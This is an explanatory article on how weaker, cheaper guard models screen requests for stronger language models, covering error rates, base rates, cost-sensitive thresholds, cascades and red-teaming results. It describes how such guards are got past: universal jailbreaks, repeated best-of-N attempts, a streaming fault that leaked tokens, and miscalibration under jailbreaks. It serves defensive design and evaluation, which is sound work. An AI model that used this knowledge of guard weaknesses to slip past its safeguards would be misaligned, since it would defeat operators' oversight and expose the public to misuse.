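# When a Weaker, Cheaper Model Can Reliably Screen Inputs for a Stronger One

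## Background: guard models and the models they protect

A guard model is a classifier used to decide whether to allow an input to an AI system, or an exchange between the system and a user. Companies that offer large language models to the public run guards alongside them to stop misuse, such as requests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The protected model is the more capable model that answers the requests the guard lets through. A guard is an input gate if its output determines whether a request reaches the protected model.

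The guard is usually the weaker model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers that guard one of the company's strongest Claude models as "smaller automated AI systems". In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a system at Anthropic in which a guard built from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, protected Claude Opus 4, a much larger one. In such a pairing, the protected model may understand some inputs that the guard cannot. The capability gap is the difference between what the two models can interpret.

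### One request, from user to answer

Suppose a user attaches a long document and asks a question about it. The service first assembles everything the protected model will read: the question, the earlier conversation, the document, and perhaps some web search results. An input gate checks some or all of this material before the protected model starts to respond, which avoids generating responses to blocked requests. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard of this type, which classifies the user's request as "safe" or "unsafe". Operators differ in how much material they check. HaloGuard checks the user's prompt, whereas the checks on Claude Opus 5 also cover memory, files, and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A document that the user didn't write can therefore trigger a flag on Opus 5.

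If the request passes, the protected model starts to process it. At every layer, the model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which encode what it has extracted from the text so far. A very small classifier called a linear probe can check these numbers for signs of harm. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of safeguards against misuse, that this check requires access to the model's internals. A firm that rents somebody else's model over the internet does not have that access. The well-known guards that anyone can download do not need it. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compared four of them, including Meta's Llama Guard 3, and all four classify from raw text alone.

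The model then produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a guard can check the answer as it grows. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained an output guard that estimates after each token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a set level. The operator cannot take back what the user has already read. The software around the classifier also matters. In their public test, a fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the guard had flagged an answer, and this fault caused what first looked like a complete defeat of the classifiers.

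Some answers look harmless on their own but harmful when read with the request that produced them. An exchange classifier is a guard that reads the two together. This is an ordinary part of what guards do. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) lists two tasks for them, judging the user's prompt and judging the response given the prompt.

Besides these checks, the protected model's own training leads it to refuse many harmful requests. Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak, meaning a way of prompting that gets around safeguards, as successful only if the guard allows the content and the protected model still produces something harmful. They measure the guard separately from the whole system. The pass guardrail rate is the share of attacks that the guard wrongly treats as safe, and the attack success rate is the share that end in a harmful answer from the whole system. The pass guardrail rate is the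 better measure of a gate, because a low attack success rate may be mostly due to the protected model's refusals and is a poor guide to what would happen if an attacker got past them.

### In what sense the guard is weaker

When people call a guard model weaker, they usually mean that it is smaller, with fewer parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). *ExpGuard* (2026) lists the base models of several common guards: the original Llama Guard was built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, WildGuard on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and Llama Guard 3 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Guards can be much smaller. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) built one with 0.3 billion parameters and compared it with leading guards that have 7 to 27 billion.

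Computing time per input often increases with a guard's size, but it also depends on how the guard produces its verdict. Most of the larger guards generate the verdict as text, one token at a time. GLiGuard returns all its judgments after processing the input once, including whether the prompt is safe, whether the response is safe and which category of harm applies. Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and a small model that writes a page of reasoning can use more computing time per request than a larger one that answers in a word. A linear probe adds almost no computing time because it uses computation the protected model has already done.

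A guard can also be weaker than the model it protects in ways that affect whether it understands a request. It may lack the knowledge to recognize that the compound in a chemistry question is one step away from a nerve agent. It may have a shorter context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A guard that reads a few thousand tokens, placed before a model that reads hundreds of thousands, has to work on excerpts and may miss harm that depends on how distant passages fit together. It may also cover fewer languages or media. A text-only guard cannot check an image, even when the image contains half of the request. Large models themselves have trouble with languages that have little training data. Wang and colleagues survey work that found their safety training less robust in languages such as Zulu, and there is no obvious reason for a smaller guard to do better.

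Size and computing time determine a guard's cost, while the capability gap consists of differences in knowledge, context and coverage. Cost and capability are only loosely correlated. Zaratiana and colleagues conclude that compact models like theirs can approach the accuracy of much larger guards, which could reduce the cost of screening. However, a benchmark on which small and large guards score alike probably contains few inputs that only the large ones can interpret correctly.

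A guard model's lack of knowledge also causes both missed threats and false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. A guard that cannot tell this work from weapons work must either miss some weapons work or flag a great deal of vaccine work.

### Why operators accept a weaker guard

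Guard models are usually smaller than the models they protect, mainly to save compute. A guard has to check all traffic, nearly all of which is harmless. If it were as large as the protected model, it would process every prompt a second time, using as much compute as the first. Even small guards can add substantial compute. The classifiers of Sharma and colleagues increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic reports an increase of roughly 1% for their successor, with most of the saving coming from a very lightweight check that handles most of the traffic.

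Wang and colleagues measure delay as the average response time with the guard minus the average without it. With an input gate, the user waits through this delay before seeing anything, because the answer cannot begin to appear until the guard has checked the input. A guard that reads the finished answer makes the user wait longer, but checking the answer while it streams avoids most of that wait.

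Guard models are also easier to update than the models they protect, because retraining a small classifier takes far less work. This advantage is less obvious than saving money but may matter as much. In June 2026 the US government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. By the end of that month Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more innocent coding requests. Updates can also make a guard less restrictive. In August the company rewrote the natural-language rules from which it generates the biology guard's training data, and retrained the guard. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of biology requests that the system diverted to a weaker model by about 85%.

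Operators can also tolerate a weaker guard because they do not rely on it alone. Anthropic lists access controls, the protected model's own safety training and later monitoring of usage as further layers. How much these layers help depends on whether they fail on different inputs, since a second safeguard adds little if the same attack defeats both.

### Counting the errors

A guard can make two kinds of error, which a table of counts shows separately. In an invented example, a service receives 100,100 requests in a day, of which 100 are harmful.

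| | Guard flags | Guard lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |
| All requests | 590 | 99,510 | 100,100 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the guard flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The miss rate is one minus recall, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the guard flags, here 500 out of 100,000, or 0.5%. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful, here about 0.1%.

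The base rate strongly affects what share of flagged requests are actually harmful. This guard wrongly flags only one harmless request in 200, yet about 85% of the requests it flags are harmless, because harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones. If the number of harmful requests fell to 50 and the guard stayed the same, that figure would rise to about 92%.

Publications do not always make clear which of these rates they report. Cunningham and colleagues state that their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, while Anthropic's summary of the same work calls 0.05% the refusal rate on harmless queries. These are different quantities. In the table, the guard flags 0.59% of all traffic and 0.5% of harmless traffic. The two rates are nearly equal when harmful requests are very rare, and an operator can measure the flag rate without knowing which requests were harmful.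 Recall cannot be measured this way, because operators have no list of the harmful requests the guard missed.

Most guards produce a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the guard flags a case. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately flags a band of requests that it knows are probably benign. It calls this band a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that asking the new model "What is protein?" triggered the filter. Changing the threshold only moves a guard along its existing trade-off between missed harm and false positives. To catch more harm at the same false positive rate, the guard must get better at distinguishing harmful requests from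 harmless ones.

### What a gate can do with a flagged case

The simplest response is to refuse. Claude Opus 5 does this with attempts to extract its internal reasoning, which its classifiers block outright.

A gate can instead escalate the case to a more accurate and more expensive classifier, an arrangement called a cascade. Anthropic compares this to referring a customer to a manager. The advantage is that a false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but does not by itself cause a refusal.

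It can also let the protected model answer under tighter limits. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes training the model so that the company can make it refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

The gate can instead send the request to a less capable model. When the biology guard on Fable 5 fires, the system sends the request to Claude Opus 5, which has less biological skill and so is less useful to a malicious user. A student whose innocent question trips the guard still gets a decent answer, so the operator can set a much lower threshold. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries redirected this way. The arrangement protects only against harms that the weaker model cannot assist with, so that model needs its own safeguards, which Anthropic's fallback models have.

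The operator also has to decide whether to tell the user that a safeguard has been triggered. Anthropic first planned to degrade Fable 5's answers silently when a prompt seemed aimed at building rival language models. Researchers objected, and within about a day the company decided to switch models visibly instead. It gave this reason for its original plan: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A user can learn a little from each visible refusal about which prompts trigger the safeguard.

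### Two meanings of "reliable"

Most users never adjust their inputs in response to what the guard blocks, but an adaptive attacker does. Calling a guard reliable can therefore mean either that it works on ordinary users' inputs or that it also works against adaptive attackers.

Average reliability is measured on ordinary traffic as the share of requests the guard gets wrong, as in the table. Adversarial reliability concerns the worst input that somebody can find. Wang and colleagues write the attacker's goal as a maximum over all possible prompts, reached by the prompt most likely to yield a harmful answer. A guard can do well on average and still fail badly on the worst input. For example, a guard might catch 999 of every 1,000 harmful requests in ordinary traffic and miss the last because it arrives in a form the guard cannot read. Its recall on that traffic is 99.9%, but its recall is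 zero against an attacker who has discovered that form and uses nothing else.

A guard model is more likely to fail at least once when an attacker can try repeatedly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of the model without its production classifiers, in which automated attackers adjust their approach over several turns. The defence succeeds only if it holds in all *n* attempts the attacker is allowed. By the same standard, if each attempt had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past a guard model, the guard would block 1,000 attempts in a row only about 37% of the time (0.999 to the power of 1,000). Real attempts are not independent, because the attacker learns from each failure.

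A high score on a fixed collection of known attacks falls between the two meanings, and readers easily mistake it for the stronger one. The attacks are hostile, but they do not change in response to the system being tested. Such collections also tend to make newer systems look better than they are. OpenAI notes that its older models did worse on one collection partly because its attacks were designed to defeat them, and warns that the scores do not represent performance on real traffic.

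Adversarial reliability is usually estimated by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat the safeguard, and the results depend on who is trying. Cunningham and colleagues set the main threshold of one two-stage system so that the classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They then paid participants to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that defeats the safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain. No participant found a strategy that made the system answer all the test questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. Expert attackers outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Nobody could have predicted either result from the 0.1% flag rate, which was the same for both groups.

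## Setting the error rates the gate must meet

An operator needs to decide how many errors of each kind the gate may make before comparing guard models. Otherwise, the gate will have whatever error rates the chosen model produces at its default threshold.

### When blocking is worth the cost

Let R be the cost of refusing one harmless request, and L the cost of letting one harmful request through. Suppose a request has probability p of being harmful. Blocking it costs R if it was harmless, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p)R. Letting it through costs L if it was harmful, so the expected cost of allowing it is pL. Blocking is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)R, which rearranges to:

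block when p > R / (R + L)

This follows the general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. The blocking threshold depends only on how much worse a missed harm is than a false refusal. If the two are equally bad, the gate should block any request that is more likely harmful than not. If a missed harm is 999 times as bad, the gate should block any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful, even though most requests near that threshold are innocent. The paper gives the example of a bank that declines a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

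L should include only the harm that blocking would have prevented. If the attacker can get the same answer from a textbook, L is small, even if the attacker's plan is terrible. R depends on what happens after a flag, and is lower if a weaker model answers the request instead. L and R also differ between subjects. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) accounts for this by giving each case its own threshold, so a gate can be stricter about pathogens than about petty fraud.

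The rule needs a probability that is correct for the operator's own traffic, and a guard's raw score may be far from that. Suppose half the examples in a guard's training data were harmful, and the guard gives a request a score of 0.99. In a population like the training data, the odds that the request is harmful are 99 to 1. If only one in 100,000 real requests is harmful, Elkan's correction for a new base rate lowers the probability to about 0.1%. The correction assumes that harmful requests look the same in both populations, and attackers who adapt to the guard have a strong incentive to break that assumption.

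### When nobody can price a missed harm

An operator can estimate R from how many users complain or leave after a false refusal. L is much harder to estimate for rare, severe harms. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models the expected harm from misuse as the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from a success. To find L for a single request, the operator would need to know how much the answer raises the chance of a successful attack and how bad the attack would be.

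For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence for a numerical estimate. There have been practically no successful sophisticated attacks in modern times, so there is no record of how often attackers get past each step. Cybercrime is better documented, but the estimate they use for global damage, $500 billion a year, has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Expert opinion doesn't narrow the range much. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, respondents put substantial probability on both catastrophic and moderately severe outcomes.

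When L is much larger than R, the threshold is close to R/L, so a tenfold error in L causes a tenfold error in the threshold. Suppose R is $1 and an attack would do $1 billion of damage, roughly the level at which a risk counts as catastrophic under California's SB-53. If an answer raises the chance of that attack by one in a million, L is $1,000 and the threshold is about 0.1%. At one in 10,000, L is $100,000 and the threshold is about 0.001%. The biological evidence that Anterola and colleagues review would not settle which of these probabilities is right.

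Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, remark that assigning these costs is sometimes "difficult or immoral", and describe an alternative, the Neyman-Pearson approach, in which the operator limits one error rate and minimizes the other. For a gate, the limit can be a refusal budget (a maximum false positive rate) or a recall floor (a minimum share of harmful requests caught). Cunningham and colleagues used both in their two-stage system. They applied the 0.1% budget to the main classifier and set the first-stage classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming.

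If an operator limits only one error rate, the other can turn out very high, as *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) warns. For *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a team at Google DeepMind trained small classifiers on Gemini's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their chosen design missed 16.7% of short attack prompts at a setting that flagged 0.21% of short ordinary prompts, and 8.6% at a less strict setting that flagged 0.7%. An operator who had limited only the false flags might not have noticed how many attacks were missed. It is safer to limit both rates. If no threshold meets both limits, the guard fails, and the operator needs a better one or has to relax one of the limits openly.

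A budget also needs a margin for sampling error. Suppose an operator with a budget of 0.1% tests a guard on 10,000 harmless prompts and picks the threshold that flags exactly 10. The true rate is about as likely to be above 0.1% as below it. To be 95% confident of staying within the budget, the operator would need a threshold that flags no more than 4.

### Ten million requests a day

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A gate with 95% recall catches 95 of them and misses 5. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also refuses about 10,000 harmless requests. Of its roughly 10,095 refusals, fewer than 1% are correct. Perfect recall would barely change this share, but a lower false positive rate changes it a great deal:

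| False positive rate | Harmless requests refused per day | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.94% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 49% |

Security researchers have known about this problem for decades. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught all 20 and raised a false alarm on only one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would still be false. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness more than the detection rate does, and expected staff to learn to ignore a system whose alarms were mostly wrong.

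Results from tests where harmful cases are common can therefore mislead. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI agents that go rogue, includes a detector with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false positive rate. About 60% of its flags are correct on the benchmark, where 8.1% of cases are rogue. With the same error rates on the 10 million requests above, about one flag in 5,900 would be correct.

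A gate can be worth using even if few of its refusals are correct. The gate in the example refuses one harmless request in 1,000, or about 105 for every harmful request it catches. It is better than no gate if missing a harmful request is more than 105 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, which is easily the case for requests for help with a biological weapon. However, the same flags would be a very poor basis for reporting users to the police, and a human reviewer would have to read about 10,000 innocent requests a day to find 95 harmful ones.

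The base rate also explains why Kramár and colleagues, when picking thresholds, gave the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. The false positive rate applies to far more requests, so a missed attack still counts as the worse mistake under this weighting. At a base rate of one in 100,000, one missed attack counts as much as about 10,000 false refusals.

### Which metric to ask for

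Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is useless here. The gate in the example makes about 10,005 errors a day, so its accuracy is 99.9%. A gate that let everything through would make only 100 errors and score 99.999%.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, the share of flags that are correct. Precision depends on the base rate, so F1 does too. The example gate has an F1 of 0.97 on a test set in which half the requests are harmful, but only 0.02 on the service's real traffic. F1 on a balanced test set can also make two guards look equally good when they would perform very differently in use. A second guard with 99% recall and a 5% false positive rate would also score 0.97 on that test set, but it would refuse 500,000 harmless requests a day instead of 10,000.

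The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it does not depend on the base rate. But it averages over every possible false positive rate, and an operator can use only the lowest ones. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) compared monitors on 647 harmful requests, each written in three ways from indirect to blunt. On the indirect versions, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.91, and gpt-oss-safeguard, a large text guard from OpenAI, had 0.86. With both thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the probe caught 43% of the indirect requests and the text guard caught 59%, so choosing by AUC would have meant picking the worse monitor at that false positive rate.

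A gate is best judged by its recall at a fixed, low false positive rate that matches the refusal budget. Even Karne's 1% false positive rate is ten times too high for the service above, where it would cause 100,000 false refusals a day.

Measured recall also depends on which harmful requests are in the test set. When Karne counted only the indirect requests that the protected model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, would answer, the probe's recall fell to 21%, and recall for the four text guards ranged from 4% to 55%. A test set full of requests that the model would refuse anyway overstates how well a guard catches the ones the model would answer, where the guard's verdict matters most. Operators should still score the guard's verdict separately from the model's refusals, but they should report recall on the requests the model answers.

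False positives need a similar breakdown, because they fall unevenly on users. In the Google DeepMind tests, one probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts but 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions that resembled attacks. A service could stay well within an overall limit on false positives while refusing a large share of what security professionals ask. A usable requirement might therefore be that the guard must catch 95% of the harmful requests the protected model would answer, at a threshold that flags at most 0.1% of harmless traffic and 2% of harmless security questions.

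### Attackers who try again

Recall of 95% is an average over a set of requests, but an attacker can try more than once. If each try independently has probability q of passing the gate, the chance that at least one of n tries passes is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per try, which grows to about 60% over 90 tries. For 1,000 tries at 0.1% each, as in the earlier example, the chance is 63%. To keep it below 1%, the chance per try would have to be about 0.001%. A gate that independently missed 5% of tries would more likely than not let one through within 14 tries. The number of users also matters, because a service that handles a million queries has to plan for the one-in-a-million query (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025).

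If a guard always gives the same verdict on the same input, resending a blocked request achieves nothing, so the formula overstates the risk from simple repetition. The protected model's answers are usually somewhat random, so its refusals offer less protection against repetition. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to a small Llama 2 model 100 times each. An AI evaluator judged that half the requests got a harmful answer at least once.

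Some requests are also much easier to get through than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this by drawing each request's chance of success from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have never succeeded then shrinks as a power of the number of tries, which is much slower than the exponential decline under equal chances. Suppose the average chance is still 0.1%, but most requests are nearly hopeless and a few are easy (a Beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 99.9). After 1,000 tries on each, about 21% of requests have succeeded at least once, compared with 63% under equal chances. But the easy requests succeed early, which helps an attacker who needs only one of them to succeed.

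So the success rate on a single try is a poor guide to the success rate after many. In their tests on GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. They could predict the success rate at 1,000 tries by fitting the distribution to 100 tries per request, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler prediction method.

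An attacker who learns from earlier tries can succeed more often than the formula for independent tries predicts, though not always. When Kramár and colleagues let an automated attacker revise its approach over up to ten turns, it did worse than repeating its first step with fresh randomness. The greater danger is a success that carries over to other questions. Once an attacker has a universal jailbreak, later tries are much more likely to succeed, so one failure of the gate can give the attacker answers across a whole subject.

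Banning accounts limits how many tries an attacker gets. If an operator bans an account after ten flags, an attacker with a 0.1% chance per try has about a 1% chance of success before losing the account, and would need around 100 accounts to make 1,000 tries. How much this helps depends on how hard new accounts are to get. Bans can also affect innocent users. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance of at least one flag, so banning people after a single flag would remove most heavy users. Ten flags would be extremely unlikely if false alarms were independent, but a vaccine researcher may trigger the guard every day for the same reason, so a rule that combines flags across an account has to allow for repeated false alarms.

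*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) converts all of this into time. The developer first sets a limit on expected harm. Red-teamers then try to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how many they get answered and how many hours it takes. Whenever the system would have banned a red-teamer, the developer leaves the account open and adds hours to that person's total, based on a separate team's estimate of how long it takes to get around the identity checks. The developer then uses a model of how long novices would persist to estimate expected harm from these hours, and compares the estimate with the limit.

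## Arranging cheap and expensive checks in a cascade

A guard cheap enough to run on every request may not be accurate enough to meet the operator's error targets. A cascade can meet them by running an expensive guard only on the requests the cheap one could not clear. Anthropic and OpenAI use cascades in their deployed safeguards. The best-known early example comes from computer vision, where engineers had a very similar problem.

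### Discarding the easy cases first

To find faces in a photograph, a detector has to check a huge number of small regions, almost none of which contain a face. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, tested their detector on images with 507 faces in about 75 million regions, or one face in roughly 148,000 regions. This is close to the base rate of one in 100,000 in the example service above.

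Viola and Jones's face detector has 38 stages. An early stage can be very crude. One version needs only about 60 processor instructions to compare the brightness of a few neighbouring rectangles, which helps find faces because eyes are usually darker than cheeks and the bridge of the nose. Viola and Jones lowered its threshold until it kept every face in a validation set, and it still discarded 60% of the other regions. Later stages are generally more complex and check only the regions that all earlier stages kept. The complete detector has 6,061 features but computes an average of 10 per region, which made it about 15 times as fast as a leading rival of similar accuracy.

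Each stage of a cascade can be bad at rejecting harmless cases, but it has to be nearly perfect at keeping the ones that matter. If an early stage of a face detector keeps a region without a face, it wastes a little computing time, but no later stage can recover a face it discards. *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004) shows that a cascade's detection rate is the product of its stages' detection rates, each measured on the cases that reach that stage. The same is true of the false positive rate. Ten stages that each keep 99% of faces and 30% of other regions together keep about 90% of faces and six in a million other regions. If each stage kept only 95% of faces, the cascade would find about 60% of them.

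Later stages also get harder cases, because earlier stages filter out the easy ones. At the same detection rate, they have higher false positive rates than they would on ordinary regions. Even so, when Viola and Jones compared a single 200-feature classifier with a cascade of ten 20-feature classifiers, the two were about equally accurate and the cascade was nearly ten times as fast. This result may not carry over to guard models, because attackers, unlike faces, adapt to the system screening them.

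### The recall and cost of a two-stage gate

Consider a gate that blocks a request only when both of its stages flag it. Let r₁ be the first stage's recall, and r₂ the second stage's recall on the harmful requests that the first stage sends on. Then:

total recall = r₁ × r₂

Since r₂ cannot be more than 1, total recall cannot exceed r₁, the first stage's recall. The false positive rate is also a product, the share of harmless requests that the first stage escalates times the share of those that the second stage flags.

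Let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of running each stage once, and e the escalation rate. Every request pays for the first stage and a fraction e also pays for the second, so:

average cost per request = c₁ + e·c₂

Suppose the service with 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, has a first stage that costs 1 unit per request and a second-stage guard that costs 20. The table compares two first-stage thresholds with running the guard on every request. In all three cases, we assume the guard catches 97% of the harmful requests it receives.

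| | Escalate 5% | Escalate 1% | Expensive guard on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage recall | 99% | 90% | none used |
| Total recall | 96% | 87% | 97% |
| Harmful requests missed per day | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Expensive checks per day | 500,000 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Average cost per request | 2.0 | 1.2 | 20 |

Escalating 5% of traffic gives almost the same recall as the expensive guard for a tenth of the cost. Cutting escalation to 1% lowers the cost from 2.0 to 1.2 but roughly triples the number of misses. Most of the saving comes from not running the expensive guard on the easiest 95% of requests, and reducing escalation further saves much less.

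In a cascade, the second stage can also have a higher false positive rate than the overall refusal budget. A limit of 0.1% allows 10,000 false refusals a day, so if 500,000 requests reach the second stage, it can flag 2% of them by mistake and stay within the limit. But the harmless requests that reach it are the ones that look most like harmful ones, so a guard's false positive rate on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to whether it can meet that 2% limit.

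A cascade costs less than the expensive guard alone only if the escalation rate e is below 1 − c₁/c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the costs per input of the first and second stages. If the second stage costs 20 times as much as the first, any escalation rate below 95% saves money. If it costs twice as much, the rate has to be below 50%.

### Which requests are worth a second check

The first stage gives the operator an estimate p of the probability that a request is harmful. As before, R is the cost of refusing a harmless request and L the cost of letting a harmful one through. Assume for now that the second stage is never wrong. The expected cost of each option is:

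- allow the request: pL
- block it: (1 − p)R
- escalate it: c₂

Escalating is better than allowing when p is above c₂/L, and better than blocking when p is below 1 − c₂/R. So the operator should escalate when:

c₂/L < p < 1 − c₂/R

If R is 1, L is 10,000 and c₂ is 0.01, a false refusal is 100 times as bad as running a second check. The second check is then worth running when the probability of harm is between 0.0001% and 99%. The threshold for blocking without a second stage, about 0.01%, is well inside that range.

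In the example service, an average request has a one-in-100,000 chance of being harmful, ten times the lower limit. Without a first stage, the expensive guard would be worth running on every request. The first stage is useful because it identifies most requests as safe enough to skip that guard. At 5% escalation, it clears about 9.5 million requests, of which one is harmful, so the average cleared request is well below the limit. At 1% escalation, it clears 9.9 million, of which 10 are harmful. That average is right at the limit, so some cleared requests are almost certainly above it and should have been escalated. At these prices, the extra escalation costs about 4,000 a day and prevents nearly nine misses, worth about 87,000.

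Real second stages make mistakes, which narrows the range of harm probabilities at which escalation is worthwhile, especially at the top. Suppose the second stage catches 97% of harmful requests and flags 2% of the harmless ones it receives. The lower limit rises only to about three in a million, but the upper limit falls from 99% to about 0.3%. Above that, the 3% chance of missing a harmful request is worse than refusing outright. An operator with a strict limit on refusals may still prefer to escalate these requests, since nearly all requests just above 0.3% are harmless. Kramár and colleagues built a cascade with two such thresholds. It uses a small classifier's decision when the score is very low or very high and sends the cases in between, about 8% of the total, to a large language model. Blocking at the first stage does not remove the recall ceiling, because the gate still misses every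 harmful request that the first stage clears.

Many cascades instead escalate scores close to 0.5, where the first stage's verdict is least certain. This is reasonable if both errors are equally bad. With R and L both equal to 1, the escalation region runs from 1% to 99% and is centred on 50%. But it is badly wrong when a missed harm is 10,000 times as bad as a false refusal. A gate that escalates only scores between 0.35 and 0.65 would allow a request with a 30% chance of being harmful. The expected loss from allowing it is 3,000, compared with 0.01 for running the check.

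Like the blocking rule, these limits apply to a guard's scores only if the guard is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 1% of the requests it scores at 0.01 are harmful. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports the expected calibration error of several guards, which is the average gap between a guard's confidence and its accuracy. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. A guard can therefore classify requests well even when its scores are nearly useless as probabilities. Under jailbreak attacks, calibration was generally worse for judging prompts than for judging responses, which is a problem for input gates because they judge prompts.

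Nobody can check directly whether a score corresponds to a one-in-a-million probability, because that would take many millions of labelled requests. An operator can instead use only the order of the scores, escalating the highest-scoring 5% of traffic, or whatever share the compute budget allows, and measuring how many known attacks fall within it. The first stage then only needs to rank harmful requests above most harmless ones.

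### When low confidence is a good reason to escalate

Operators like to escalate low-confidence cases because this requires no knowledge of the second stage. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out when it is justified. If all errors cost the same, the best rule is to escalate an input when:

P(second stage is right) − P(first stage is right) > c

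Here c is the cost of running the second stage, measured in errors. The first stage's confidence estimates only one of these probabilities, the chance that the first stage is right. Using confidence alone works if sorting inputs by it also sorts them by the difference between the two stages' chances of being right. This is true when the second stage is equally reliable on every input, as in the derivation above, where it was always right.

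Escalating inputs when the first stage has low confidence can fail if the second stage is a specialist. Jitkrittum and colleagues paired a small general image classifier with a larger one trained on all the available dog pictures but only a small fraction of the other pictures. Escalating by confidence sent many non-dog pictures to the larger model, which classified them less accurately than the small one. A guard cascade could have the same problem if its second stage specialized in biology and its first stage were often unsure about fiction.

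Noisy labels also cause failures. When the researchers gave some classes random training labels, the first model had low confidence on those classes, but the second did no better, so escalating them was wasteful. Something similar probably happens with requests where a company's policy is unclear and its human labellers disagree. Both stages may score these near 0.5, and running the second does not resolve them. This is another reason not to centre the escalation region on 0.5.

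Confidence also becomes a less reliable sign of accuracy when the inputs differ from the training data. This is the most worrying failure for a gate, because attackers look for unusual inputs.

As a remedy, Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small network to predict, from the first model's outputs, how much escalating to the second model would help. The network beat using the first model's confidence alone in all three situations. It offered little or no advantage when the second model was a good generalist and the data had not shifted. It could also overfit, learning quirks of its training examples that did not carry over to new ones. Their experiments used image classifiers, but two groups have since measured similar effects in cascades of guards.

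### A small encoder in front of a large guard

In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) paired an encoder of 147 million parameters with YuFeng-XGuard, a guard model of 8 billion parameters. The encoder returns labels without generating text, and the cascade escalated a case to YuFeng-XGuard whenever the encoder's confidence was below a chosen threshold. They tested the cascade on PolyGuard, a multilingual benchmark with separate sets of prompts and responses.

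| Arrangement | Prompts escalated | F1 on prompts | Responses escalated | F1 on responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 0% | 66.2 | 0% | 49.1 |
| Cascade, escalating below 0.95 | 43% | 77.4 | 35% | 65.0 |
| Cascade, escalating below 0.99 | 62% | 81.1 | 58% | 70.2 |
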